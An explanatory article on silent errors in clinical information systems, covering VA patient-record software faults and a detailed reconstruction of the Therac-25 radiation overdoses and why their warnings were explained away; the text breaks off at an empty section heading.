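# Silent errors in clinical information systems: the Therac-25 accidents and trust in machine output

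## What a silent error is, and the systems in which it occurs

A silent error in a clinical information system is a mistake, made by or through a computer, that gives users no sign that anything is wrong. Staff see nothing unusual in the output and base the patient's treatment on it. The subject belongs to both health informatics, the study of how medicine handles information, and safety engineering. A much-cited case in safety engineering is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

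A mild example comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose hospitals installed a new version of their patient record software in the autumn of 2008. When a doctor cancelled a drug, the new version listed the cancellation under the date of the original order instead of the date of the cancellation. In hospitals that used a particular display setting, this put the cancellation at the bottom of the screen. One October morning, a clinician cancelled a drip of heparin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if it runs too long. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Defects in VA's Computerized Patient Record System Version 27* (2009), the drip stopped only when the clinician asked, four hours later, why it was still running. The fault delayed the end of at least nine infusions. The inspectors found no harm to those nine patients. They also found no definite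 injury in a random sample of 109 heparin patients from across the VA, though in one case the notes were too sparse to tell.

### Where the phrase comes from

*Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004), by Joan Ash, Marc Berg and Enrico Coiera, established the phrase "silent errors" in the field. Ash, an informatics researcher at Oregon Health & Science University, told the trade magazine *Managed Care* how the paper began, for its article *Can Computers 'Do No Harm'?*. At a conference of about 500 people in Germany, only three came to a session on the social side of health technology. One worked in the United States, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia. All three had watched hospital staff use new computer systems and had seen problems that were overlooked amid the enthusiasm of the time, so they decided to write a paper about them.

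The three researchers had worked separately, using similar methods, and each had found many cases in which a system meant to reduce errors seemed to foster them. They found the same sort of problem in three differently organised health services, which is some evidence that it was not due to one product or one country. Their studies do not show how often it happens, because they observed and collected instances but did not count them.

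Ash and her co-authors also defined these errors narrowly. They focused on errors that come from a poor match between a system and the work people do with it, and left out software bugs and hardware faults. Diagnostic Imaging's *Patient information systems spawn surprising number of medical errors* (2005) explained that testing before installation should in theory catch those. The VA's heparin fault, which was a bug, suggests that this expected too much of testing. Ten hospitals had agreed to test the software before its release, but none found the bug because none used the display setting that exposed it. Later writers have used the idea more broadly. Jabin (2026), in *Why digital health fails silently*, includes problems that enter through a system's configuration or an update. The broader sense is better for most purposes, because a nurse looking at a misleading screen cannot tell whether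 a programming mistake or a badly planned form caused it, and the cause makes no difference to the patient.

### Three conditions

An error is silent when a system's output is wrong but looks correct, and nothing independent of the system contradicts it. Staff have at least a chance of noticing an error if the output looks wrong or an independent source contradicts it.

"Wrong" has to cover more than false statements. Every line on the heparin patient's list of orders may have been true, but one of them was in the wrong place. Output can also be wrong because something is missing. Koppel et al., in *Differential Perceptions of What Constitutes a Medical Error*, ask how a user could know that a warning should have appeared but didn't. When a warning is missing, the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who needed none.

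A system's design often determines whether a mistake looks like correct output. In October 2020 a VA medical centre in Spokane, Washington, began using a new commercial record system. Doctors who ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment picked a destination from a drop-down menu. For some orders the menu offered destinations that the software could not match, and the software sent those orders to a holding file, the "unknown queue", which the hospital's staff did not know existed. To the doctor the order appeared signed and complete. In the VA's older system, the same mistake produced a warning and the doctor could not sign the order. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) puts the number of undelivered orders at more than 11,000 by June 2021, and reports that VA reviewers traced 149 adverse events to them, two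 of which they classed as major. The department's deputy secretary disputed the larger figure, arguing that about 77 per cent of the orders were for radiology and did not count as unfilled. The inspectors kept those orders in the total because radiology staff had had to deal with every one.

The remaining condition is that nothing independent contradicts the output, and when a silent error is caught, it is usually because this condition fails. In February 2010 a VA doctor looked up a woman's prescriptions in the Defense Department's records and found a drug for erectile dysfunction. The doctor was suspicious, and the military hospital that had supposedly prescribed the drug confirmed that the data belonged to somebody else. At busy times the link between the two departments failed to clear its memory, so one patient's information could appear under another's name. This happened in about one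 query in 100, according to Nextgov's *Glitch prompts VA to shut e-health data exchange with Defense* (2010). The error was also intermittent, so a second look at the same record might have shown nothing wrong. AuntMinnie's *Software glitch shuts down VA-DoD EMR data exchange* reports that the VA caught it because an employee had printed the screen.

Roger Baker, the VA's chief information officer, took the episode as a sign that the safeguards worked, "because there is always a doctor in the loop". Robert Charette, a risk consultant, thought the VA had been lucky, and wondered whether anyone would have noticed if the two drugs had had similar names. Charette's view is more convincing. The doctor caught the error by knowing, from a source other than the screen, that women are not usually prescribed erectile dysfunction drugs. If the stray prescription had been for a common blood pressure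 tablet, the same doctor would have had no reason to question it. A more recent complaint raises a similar problem. In December 2025 Donovan Smith and Butler, writing for *The Spokesman-Review* and *The Washington Post*, reported that staff using the new VA system had seen it log wrong dosages and, in one case, list a living patient as dead. The wrong dosages are harder to notice, because nothing contradicts them as plainly as a living patient contradicts a record of death.

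An *independent check* does not rely on the same data, software or judgement as the thing it tests. Two screens that draw on the same faulty database count as one source, however often they agree. An error can therefore be silent for one person and obvious to another. In the heparin case, the nurse had the list of orders to go by, while the clinician remembered writing the cancellation.

### Failures that nobody can miss

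Many computer failures are easy to see. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, asked Swiss physicians whether their electronic record system had been involved in anything risky to patients during the previous four weeks. 398 said that it had, and 372 of them gave details. In some incidents the whole system had crashed. One hospital lost its records for about an hour, and staff ordered blood tests and scans by hand. In another incident, an electronic blood order failed during an emergency, and the patient received O-negative blood, which hospitals keep for when there is no time to match. Such failures can harm patients, but staff know about them and stop relying on the computer until it works again.

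In another incident from the same survey, a physician prescribed a new dose of a steroid to start the next day and stopped the old prescription. The software changed the start date to "immediately", and the patient got a double dose. Both prescriptions looked correct. The survey also understates cases of this kind because physicians can report only what they noticed, a limitation that affects nearly all research on the subject. Ash, whose team later spent hundreds of hours watching clinicians at work, told Managed Care that at least once an hour somebody entered an order for the wrong patient and caught it, and she wondered how often such orders went unnoticed.

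Paper prescriptions can also lead to both obvious and silent errors. A pharmacist who cannot read a prescription knows it and can telephone the doctor, but one who confidently misreads the handwriting makes a silent error. *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* notes that fewer illegible prescriptions are among the benefits that hospitals expect from electronic prescribing. There is no reason to doubt this benefit, but clear type makes a wrong dose as easy to read as a right one.

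### The systems and the people who use them

A *clinical information system* is software that stores, moves or displays the information that staff use to treat patients. Ash and her co-authors call it a "patient care information system". The VA's record software in 2008 was typical. It exchanged data with 28 other programs, and clinicians used it to read and write notes, record allergies, look up results and order tests and drugs. Ordering tests and drugs this way is called *computerised order entry* (CPOE). The clinician types the order into a computer, which sends it to the pharmacy, the laboratory or the ward. Outside surgery, nearly all hospital treatment starts with an order, so if an order doesn't arrive, the patient usually doesn't get the care.

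*Decision support* is software that gives clinicians warnings, prompts or recommendations about a particular patient. Its most common output is the *alert*, an on-screen warning, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug just ordered. Users can usually override an alert. A *hard stop* is an alert that blocks the action until someone else, such as a pharmacist, releases it. People who see too many unimportant alerts tend to start ignoring all alerts, which is called *alert fatigue*.

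An *interlock*, an older engineering device than the alert, prevents a machine from operating in an unsafe state. Unlike an alert, it doesn't let the user decide whether to proceed. It can be a physical part or a piece of software. On a radiation machine, it may be a switch that keeps the beam off unless the right equipment is in the beam's path. The older VA system worked much like an interlock when it blocked signatures on invalid orders, though nobody involved used the word.

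The remaining terms concern people. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for information and one's own weighing of it. Psychologists who run experiments on it distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error* a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks an allergy because no alert appeared. In a *commission error* a person does something wrong because the system advised it. One of the Swiss physicians described a system that suggests the mealtime insulin dose for a diabetic patient even when nurses have measured the blood sugar at some other hour; a nurse who gives that dose when it is not due commits one. (Patient safety researchers also use "omission" and "commission" more loosely, for any failure to act and any wrong act, with or without a computer.)

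A silent error is an error in the machine's output, and automation bias is one possible reason a person accepts it. Automation bias implies that the person had other information available and did not use it, which is not always true. A nurse whose only source for a patient's current orders is the screen has no other information to compare it with, so it would be unfair to call that nurse biased.

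### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who investigated the Therac-25, distinguishes a system's *reliability*, meaning how rarely it misbehaves, from its *safety*, meaning whether it hurts anyone when it does. A system that seldom goes wrong earns trust, but Leveson argues that treating this trust as a judgement about safety confuses the two. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her textbook *Safeware*, she points out that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anybody. The manufacturer took this record as proof that the software was safe, and grew complacent.

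A system that makes fewer errors can still let more of them reach patients. Suppose one system errs once in 100 uses, but so visibly that staff catch 999 of every 1,000 errors. An error then reaches a patient once in 100,000 uses. Suppose another system errs only once in 10,000 uses, but nobody ever catches the error. The second system is a hundred times more reliable, yet it lets through ten times as many errors. The reliability figure leaves out the chance that an error goes unnoticed, which is close to one for a silent error. High reliability may even increase that chance, because people who have never seen a system fail have little reason to keep checking it.

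Leveson compares the Therac-25 with an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which contained one of the software faults behind the overdoses. The Therac-20 injured no one because it still had physical interlocks, many of which the manufacturer replaced with software checks on the Therac-25. Leveson argues that safety depends on the whole system in which software is used, and that no one can judge it from the software alone. In *Technology, cognition and error*, Coiera similarly argues that when a person and a hospital computer reach a decision together, how well they fit each other matters more than the quality of either by itself.

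### What a radiation machine has in common with a patient record

The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, resembled software that keeps lists of prescriptions in what staff could see. The operator positioned the patient on the table, left the shielded room, shut the door and sat down at a terminal, which listed the treatment settings with the word "verified" beside those that matched the prescription. When they worked, a camera and an intercom let the operator see and hear the patient, but neither could detect a dose of radiation, so the operator had only the machine's own reading of the dose.

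A nurse on a ward can see that a drip is running, but in a hospital without paper charts, the nurse has to check the computer to find out whether the doctor still wants it to run. This dependence is central to Jabin's theory of digital risk. According to the theory, the systems come between clinicians and the process they supervise, which makes missing, late or mismatched information hard to recognise. Staff therefore tend to find it indirectly, when two systems disagree or a patient does unexpectedly badly. Jabin bases the theory on incident reports and earlier research and does not test it, but the VA cases fit it well.

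A record system harms patients only through somebody who reads the screen and acts on it, and who may stop to think first, whereas the Therac-25 delivered the dose itself. Hospital records therefore offer more chances to catch a mistake, provided that the reader knows something the computer does not, like the clinician who remembered cancelling the heparin. The Therac-25's operators had no such knowledge. Leveson found that nothing independent checked the machine or its software, and that only the patients' reactions gave any real indication of how serious the trouble was.

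## How the Therac-25 gave an overdose and displayed an underdose

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, was selling the fully computerised version by late 1982. Five went to the United States and six stayed in Canada. No official body ever investigated the overdoses as a series. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, compiled the fullest account from court papers, letters and regulators' files. They relied on a description that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for how the software worked, and they admit that it leaves some questions open.

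### One machine, two kinds of beam

Electrons do not travel far into the body, so they suit shallow tumours. To reach deeper ones, a radiotherapy machine fires the electrons at a metal target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could deliver both electrons and X-rays, which saved a hospital from buying two machines.

The beam leaves the accelerator as a narrow stream, concentrated enough to injure anyone it touches, so equipment must spread it out or convert it to X-rays, depending on the treatment, before it reaches the patient. On the Therac-25, this equipment sat on a turntable with three positions, which Leveson and Turner describe in a sidebar, *Turntable Positioning*. In the electron position, scanning magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In the X-ray position, the beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a beam flattener, a cone-shaped block that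 made the dose even across the field. In the field-light position, there was meant to be no beam. A mirror sent ordinary light along the beam's path so that the operator could see where the radiation would fall and adjust the patient's position.

The flattener absorbs most of the radiation that enters it. To deliver a useful dose, X-ray mode therefore used a beam current (the number of electrons flowing each second) about 100 times that of electron mode.

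| Turntable position | Energy of the electrons | Beam current | Equipment in the beam's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 5 to 25 MeV | Low | Scanning magnets, ion chamber |
| X-ray | 25 MeV | About 100 times higher | Target, flattener, ion chamber |
| Field light | No beam | None | Mirror, no ion chamber |

(MeV stands for million electron volts, a measure of the energy each electron carries. An ion chamber is an instrument that measures radiation.)

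The basic hazard of such a machine is a mismatch between the rows of this table. If the accelerator produces the X-ray current while the target and flattener are out of the way, an electron beam about 100 times too strong hits the patient. NYU's *Class 10 CS 202* (2025), a set of lecture notes for a computer science course, says that the danger lies in the current and that the 1993 article confuses current with energy. The criticism is fair, because the first patient at Tyler was prescribed 22 MeV electrons and X-ray mode ran at 25 MeV, so an error in the energy alone would have been small.

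Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to guard against a mismatch between the turntable position and the beam, but AECL relied on software for much of this protection. Three small switches on the turntable signalled its position to the computer, which also moved the turntable, set the beam and checked whether the two matched.

### The first accident at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons over an area of 10 by 17 cm. The centre had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 in two years without a serious accident. The operator settled him face down on the table and went out to the terminal.

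She had done the job for some time and typed fast. She entered "x" for X-ray, the usual treatment, as the beam type, then noticed that it should have been "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up and changed the letter. The other settings were correct, so she pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. AECL had added this shortcut because operators complained that data entry took too long. According to another of Leveson and Turner's sidebars, *The Operator Interface*, the company changed the software before the first installation so that pressing return copied a value instead of making the operator retype it.

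The screen now showed "verified" and "beam ready". "Verified" meant that the settings she had made by hand in the treatment room, such as the machine's angle and the field size, matched those on the terminal. A sample screen in *Medical Devices* shows the word beside six such settings, but not beside the beam type or energy. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, no part of the software checked whether the beam the machine was about to produce suited the equipment on the turntable.

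The operator pressed "B" to turn the beam on. After a moment the machine stopped and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". After a pause, she could continue by pressing "P", for proceed, whereas the machine's more serious kind of shutdown, a "treatment suspend", required a full reset. A sheet on the side of the machine listed Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, but the centre had no document explaining what this meant. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. AECL had expected only its own staff to see such messages, during development.

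The dose display suggested an underdose. The operator had requested 202 monitor units, the units in which the machine measured its own output, and the display showed that it had delivered 6. She was used to stoppages that had only wasted time, so she pressed "P". The machine stopped again, with the same message and the same low reading.

The patient had felt a thump and heat, as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and had heard a buzzing sound. He knew from eight earlier treatments that he should feel nothing. He was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him, which felt like an electric shock through his arm. The intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator didn't know what had happened until the patient pounded on the treatment room door.

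A doctor saw intense reddening of the patient's skin but suspected only an electric shock and sent him home. The hospital's physicist checked the machine's calibration and found it normal. Staff used the machine on other patients for the rest of the day.

Later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription. This ratio depended on more than the hundredfold current. The beam reached the patient unscanned, presumably because settings meant for X-rays did not use the scanning magnets, so it struck a spot about 1 cm across instead of spreading over the whole field. That concentration raised the dose, while the short exposure, less than a second, lowered it. Over the following weeks the man lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and one of his vocal cords stopped working, which left him unable to speak. He died five months after the accident.

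The machine stopped and displayed a malfunction, but the screen indicated only that the treatment had been interrupted, not that the patient had received a massive overdose. The low reading did more harm than a blank display would have. A patient who has received 6 units out of 202 needs the other 196, so the reading made a second dose look like correct treatment.

### The second accident, and how Fritz Hager reproduced the fault

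The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, after AECL's engineers had tested it for a day without producing a Malfunction 54. On Friday 11 April, the same operator prepared a man with skin cancer on the side of his face for electron treatment. Again she typed "x", noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", returned to the bottom of the screen and saw "beam ready". She turned on the beam, and within seconds the machine stopped with Malfunction 54.

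This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard a loud noise from the machine. She ran into the room, where the patient was moaning and trying to remove the tape that held his head still. He told the staff that he had seen a flash of light, heard a sizzling like frying eggs and felt "fire" on his face. He became disoriented, fell into a coma and died on 1 May. The autopsy showed acute radiation injury to the right temporal lobe of the brain and the brain stem.

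The screen showed the operator the same message as in March. She responded differently because she could hear the patient, and no doubt also because she remembered the earlier accident. The intercom was an independent check, but it could reveal an overdose only after it had happened, and a single overdose could be fatal.

Fritz Hager, the centre's physicist, took the machine out of service at once and tried to reproduce the fault. The operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine account of the accidents, describes the two of them staying at the console that Friday after everyone else had gone home, repeatedly moving the cursor up and changing "x" to "e" for hours. Eventually they got Malfunction 54 and worked out that the overdose occurred if the operator made the correction quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to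 produce it at will.

When an AECL engineer telephoned the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. This probably explains why the tests after the March accident had found nothing. An engineer testing carefully types more slowly than an operator doing routine work, so the fault appeared only when someone practised entered the data. Ed Miller, an FDA official who dealt with the case, concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. Leveson and Turner report his view and argue that designers should assume such errors will remain and make them harmless.

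When Hager then measured the dose, his instrument read about 804 rads, but he realised that its ion chamber had saturated, meaning the radiation exceeded what it could measure. He adjusted his equipment and found that the dose was somewhere over 4,000 rads. Two days after the accident, AECL reported 25,000 rads at the centre of the field, about thirty times Hager's first reading. The true doses will never be known exactly. Clinics that simulated the fault got very different results, because the machine delivered radiation in pulses and the software set the starting pulse rate differently on different machines.

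Hager's first reading also shows that an independent instrument can share the weakness of the machine it tests. His chamber was separate from the machine's, but both read far too low. He was not misled because he knew the limits of his instrument and did not assume the reading was correct.

### Eight seconds

The program ran several tasks at the same time. One handled the keyboard, one moved the turntable and one took the machine through the stages of treatment. They exchanged information through shared variables, memory that more than one task could read or change. A sidebar, *Therac-25 software development and design*, notes that the program had no real way to coordinate the tasks apart from these variables. This left it open to *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on the order in which tasks happen to run.

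Two shared variables were involved in the Tyler accidents. One was a flag that marked data entry as complete. The keyboard task set it when the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The flag stayed set even if the operator then moved the cursor back up to make a correction.

The other variable held a two-byte code for the type and energy of the beam. The turntable task read one byte and moved the turntable to match. The data-entry routine, part of the task that controlled the treatment, read the other byte and used it to look up the beam settings. The keyboard task always wrote both bytes together, so they agreed in memory, but the turntable task and the data-entry routine could read them at different times.

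After looking up the beam settings, the data-entry routine set the bending magnets, which steer the beam inside the machine. It set them one after another, with a pause for each, which took about eight seconds in total. The programmer had foreseen that an operator might make a correction during this time, so the program checked for corrections during a pause, but only if another flag showed that magnet-setting was in progress. By mistake, the program cleared this flag at the end of the first pause instead of after the last magnet, so it did not check for corrections during the rest of the eight seconds.

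The sequence at Tyler therefore ran roughly like this:

| Time | The operator | The software |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Has typed "x" and moves down the screen | Looks up the settings for an X-ray beam, with its high current, and begins to set the magnets |
| First pause | Is still moving down, or has just reached the command line | Looks for a correction, finds none and clears the flag, so that it will not look again |
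| Rest of the eight seconds | Moves up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line | Writes the electron code into both bytes and moves the turntable to the electron position, but keeps the X-ray beam settings |
| After about eight seconds | Sees "beam ready" | Finishes the magnets, finds data entry marked as complete and moves on to the next stage |
| Treatment | Presses "B" | Sends the X-ray current through the electron equipment |

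Everything the operator could check was correct. The screen showed "e", as the doctor had prescribed, and the turntable was in the electron position. Only the beam settings were out of date, and the screen did not display them. Rereading the prescription, the one precaution open to her, would not have revealed the error. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that a manufacturer cannot leave operators to verify a machine's behaviour without giving them a way to detect errors, and that investigators still blame operators for design faults. Such blame would have been unfair to the Tyler operator. She corrected a common typing slip before it could have any effect, and the correction triggered the fault.

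Some of the finer details are in doubt, and NYU's lecture notes on the same fault call their version a best guess. But AECL's repairs fit the explanation. The company moved the instruction that cleared the magnet flag so that it came after the last magnet, and added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line.

### Why the display read low

An ion chamber measures radiation by collecting the electric charge that the radiation releases inside it. The reading is reliable as long as the chamber can collect this charge about as fast as it appears. At Tyler, the concentrated beam released far more charge than the chambers could collect, so they saturated and the display showed a low dose.

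If 202 monitor units corresponded to 180 rads, then 6 units corresponded to about 5 rads. The real dose was at least 16,500 rads, so the display was too low by a factor of about 3,000. An AECL engineer said the sizzling that the second patient heard was the sound of the chambers saturating. According to an FDA memorandum quoted in *The Operator Interface*, the program did not warn the operator when this happened. A reading from a saturated chamber therefore looked the same as a correct reading of a small dose.

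The chambers gave a false reading only under an extreme overdose, when an accurate one mattered most. They worked for ordinary doses and moderate errors, which is presumably why years of use and calibration checks raised no doubts about them. Hager's calibration check after the March accident could not have exposed the failure because it tested the machine under normal conditions.

The machine did react to the overdose by shutting off the beam. One circuit monitored the size of each pulse that the ion chambers registered and stopped the beam after three high readings in a row. That took 0.3 seconds, the same interval that Leveson and Turner give for the shutdown in the Tyler accidents, so this circuit very probably explains why the machine stopped. At the X-ray current, 0.3 seconds was long enough for a fatal dose. The machine therefore seems to have registered pulses that were too large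 while it displayed a total that was far too small. The operator could see only the total and a message that could mean either an overdose or an underdose.

### Yakima, January 1987

The last of the six accidents had a different cause. On 17 January 1987, a man with cancer came to Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State for a total dose of 86 rads. He was to receive two exposures of 4 and 3 rads, to make pictures on a film under his body, and then 79 rads of X-rays. After the two film exposures, the operator went into the treatment room to remove the film and check the patient's position, but forgot to remove the film. The operator turned the machine's turntable to the field-light position so that the light would show where the beam would fall. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the X-ray position. Nobody is sure whether he pressed the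 button in the room or typed the command at the terminal.

The screen showed "beam ready" and the operator turned on the beam. The display showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, perhaps with a message that vanished before he could read it, and he pressed "P". The machine paused again. He heard the patient speak over the intercom but could not make out the words, so he went in, and the patient described a burning feeling in his chest. The terminal still showed 7 rads, the total of the two film exposures. AECL's first measurements suggested that each attempt had delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000, about 90 to 115 times the prescription. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose. His family sued, claiming that the overdose had shortened his life and added to his suffering.

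At Yakima, the turntable had stayed in the field-light position, with only the mirror in the beam's path. That position has no ion chamber because no beam is expected there, so the dose probably went unmeasured. This would explain why the display showed no dose, rather than a small one as at Tyler, where the beam overwhelmed the ion chamber. In both cases, the display made it look as if the patient had not received the radiation.

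The software had a check for this situation. While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran repeatedly, often several hundred times for one patient, and added one to a variable called Class3 each time. Another task read Class3. If the value was not zero, this task checked the turntable and held back the beam if the position was wrong. If the value was zero, it skipped the check, because zero was supposed to mean that everything was consistent.

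Class3 was stored in one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. At Yakima the operator gave the "set" command just as the check was skipped, and the full X-ray current came on with neither the target nor the flattener in place and without scanning.

The program only needed to record a yes or a no here, so a counter was an odd choice. NYU suggests it was chosen because, on that computer, an instruction to add one probably took up less memory than an instruction to store a fixed value. AECL corrected the program by having it store a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

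A fault like this is very hard to find by trial and error. If the routine ran once every program cycle, or every tenth of a second, Class3 would have reached zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. Hager could learn to reproduce the Tyler fault by typing faster, but no skill would have helped at Yakima, and the investigators never reproduced that fault on the machine. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, then examined the program and found the error.

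The best physical evidence was a film that the operator had mistakenly left under the patient, which recorded the beam independently of the machine's software and ion chambers. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with X-ray settings and the turntable in the field-light position, and the two films appeared to match. The burn on the patient's skin also supported this result, because it developed stripes that matched the slots in a tray that had been in the beam's path.

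Accounts differ on whether the same error caused the earlier overdoses. Rose states as fact that it caused the accidents at Hamilton, Ontario, and at Yakima in 1985. Leveson and Turner report that Miller of the FDA thought it probably caused the Hamilton accident, but they hold that nobody can now determine which errors caused the first three overdoses. Their caution seems right, given how little evidence survives from those cases.

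### The same bug on the Therac-20

The two programming faults were unrelated, but they had the same result because nothing outside the software prevented a wrong setting from harming the patient. According to NYU's notes, a final check that all the settings were consistent, made just before the beam came on, would have prevented both kinds of accident. This is convincing for Tyler, where the program had no such check. It is less convincing for Yakima, where the program had a check on the turntable's position but skipped it, and a final check in software could also have contained a mistake. The notes also recommend hardware interlocks, and the history of an older machine supports that recommendation.

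The Therac-20, which AECL had developed with the French company CGR, also offered both electrons and X-rays. AECL's engineers used some of its software for the Therac-25's electron mode, though the company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know this until the same bug turned up in both machines. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. At first he could not find it, but he had noticed that the machine, which the centre used to teach students, blew fuses and tripped its circuit breakers whenever a new class started. This might happen three times a week for a while and then not again for months.

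Borger worked out that new students in Chicago made many kinds of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. By experimenting, he found that particular sequences of corrections coincided with the blown fuses. After two months, he had traced the blown fuses to the same bug that had killed two people at Tyler, Texas, where the operator's quick typing had exposed it.

On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because separate protective circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong. These circuits did not depend on the software, so they worked regardless of what the program had recorded as complete. The comparison is about as close to an experiment as accident research usually gets, since the same programming error occurred on two machines with very different protective hardware. It cannot show that hardware circuits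 would have stopped every fault on the Therac-25, because Borger studied only one, but it supports Leveson's argument that no one can judge software apart from the system around it.

The protective circuits made the error visible as well as harmless, because a machine with a blown fuse stops working until someone repairs it. The fuses in Chicago had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine. They showed that something was wrong, but not that the software was the cause. Borger made the connection only after two patients treated on another machine had died.

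## Why the warnings from six accidents were explained away

The Therac-25 overdosed three women, in Georgia, Ontario and Washington State, before it fatally injured two men at Tyler in the spring of 1986. All three women developed visible injuries. AECL told the hospitals in Georgia and Washington that its machine could not have malfunctioned in the way they feared. In Ontario, AECL accepted that something had gone wrong but blamed a switch.

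### The safety analysis of 1983

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, soon after it went on sale, using a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. The analyst gives each basic failure a probability, multiplies the probabilities where several independent failures must coincide, and adds them, as an approximation, where any one would be enough. Leaving a failure out of the tree has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

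According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's report assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It also assumed that a computer would go wrong only because of faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. Its fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion and "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, but the report justified neither number.

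Leveson and Turner give no unit for these figures. If the first meant 4 in a billion treatments, the computer should have selected the wrong mode about once in 250 million treatments, but the first overdose came after some tens of thousands of uses. The figure may have been a fair estimate of how often a broken component would cause this error, but it did not account for a working computer running a faulty program, which caused the later accidents.

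### Kennestone, June 1985

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old manicurist came to the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia, for what Rose reports was her twelfth radiation treatment. Surgeons had removed a tumour from her breast, and the nearby lymph nodes were now being treated, this time with a 10 MeV electron beam near the collarbone. When the machine came on, she felt a "tremendous force of heat". She said the technician had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. Her skin felt warm but had no mark on it.

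The area soon reddened and swelled, her shoulder locked, and she had spasms. Doctors admitted her to a hospital in Atlanta, but her oncologists kept sending her to Kennestone for more treatment on the same machine. Redness is common after radiotherapy, and her oncologist at first attributed it to the cancer or a normal reaction. About two weeks after the accident, Tim Still, the Kennestone physicist, noticed a matching patch of red on her back, as if a burn had passed through her body. Even then the hospital could not explain it. The director of radiation oncology later said that the staff had never seen an overdose of that size.

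Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm, and was in constant pain. The hospital had no printed record of the treatment because the machine's printout was switched off.

Still had asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could produce an electron beam without the scanning that spreads it out. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it could not. AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the accident to it until it received the patient's lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had asked it "some rather odd questions". Still said that AECL was officially notified of the suit in November 1985. Leveson and Turner partly support him, concluding that some AECL administrators must have known by then because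 the patient filed the suit on 13 November. They found no sign that the company investigated at the time.

The hospital had no legal duty to tell the FDA. Until Congress changed the law in 1990, only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries from medical devices, and many of them did not. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the 48 most serious device recalls of 1983 to 1988. For nearly half of them, the FDA had no problem report on file when it assessed the danger. GAO's testimony that November, *Medical Devices*, said that only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. The other clinics with a Therac-25 therefore heard nothing about Kennestone.

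### Hamilton, July 1985

Seven weeks later, on 26 July, a 40-year-old woman came to the Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic in Hamilton for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. The machine stopped after five seconds. The screen showed an "H-tilt" error, a treatment pause and the words "no dose". The operator pressed "P" (proceed) four times, and the same thing happened each time. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended the treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with the machine, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

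The patient described a burning sensation, an "electric tingling shock", in her hip. On 29 July she came back with pain and severe swelling, and the clinic, suspecting radiation, took the machine out of service. She died of her cancer in November. The autopsy showed that, had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation damage. An AECL technician later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

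Pressing "P" four times was standard procedure, and the screen showed that the patient had received nothing, so it looks reckless only in hindsight. Stoppages were also very common. *The Operator Interface* quotes an operator from one of the accidents, who testified that it was "not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine" and that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She had been taught in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, or one every 12 minutes over an eight-hour day.

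The therapist attributed those 40 malfunctions to underdoses, and may often have been right. When the machine's users met the following year, they discussed design problems that caused real underdosing of 10 to 30 per cent. An operator who believed a low dose reading was therefore relying on experience that had nearly always confirmed it. The overdoses produced perhaps a dozen stoppages in all, among what must have been many thousands of harmless ones.

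### Five orders of magnitude

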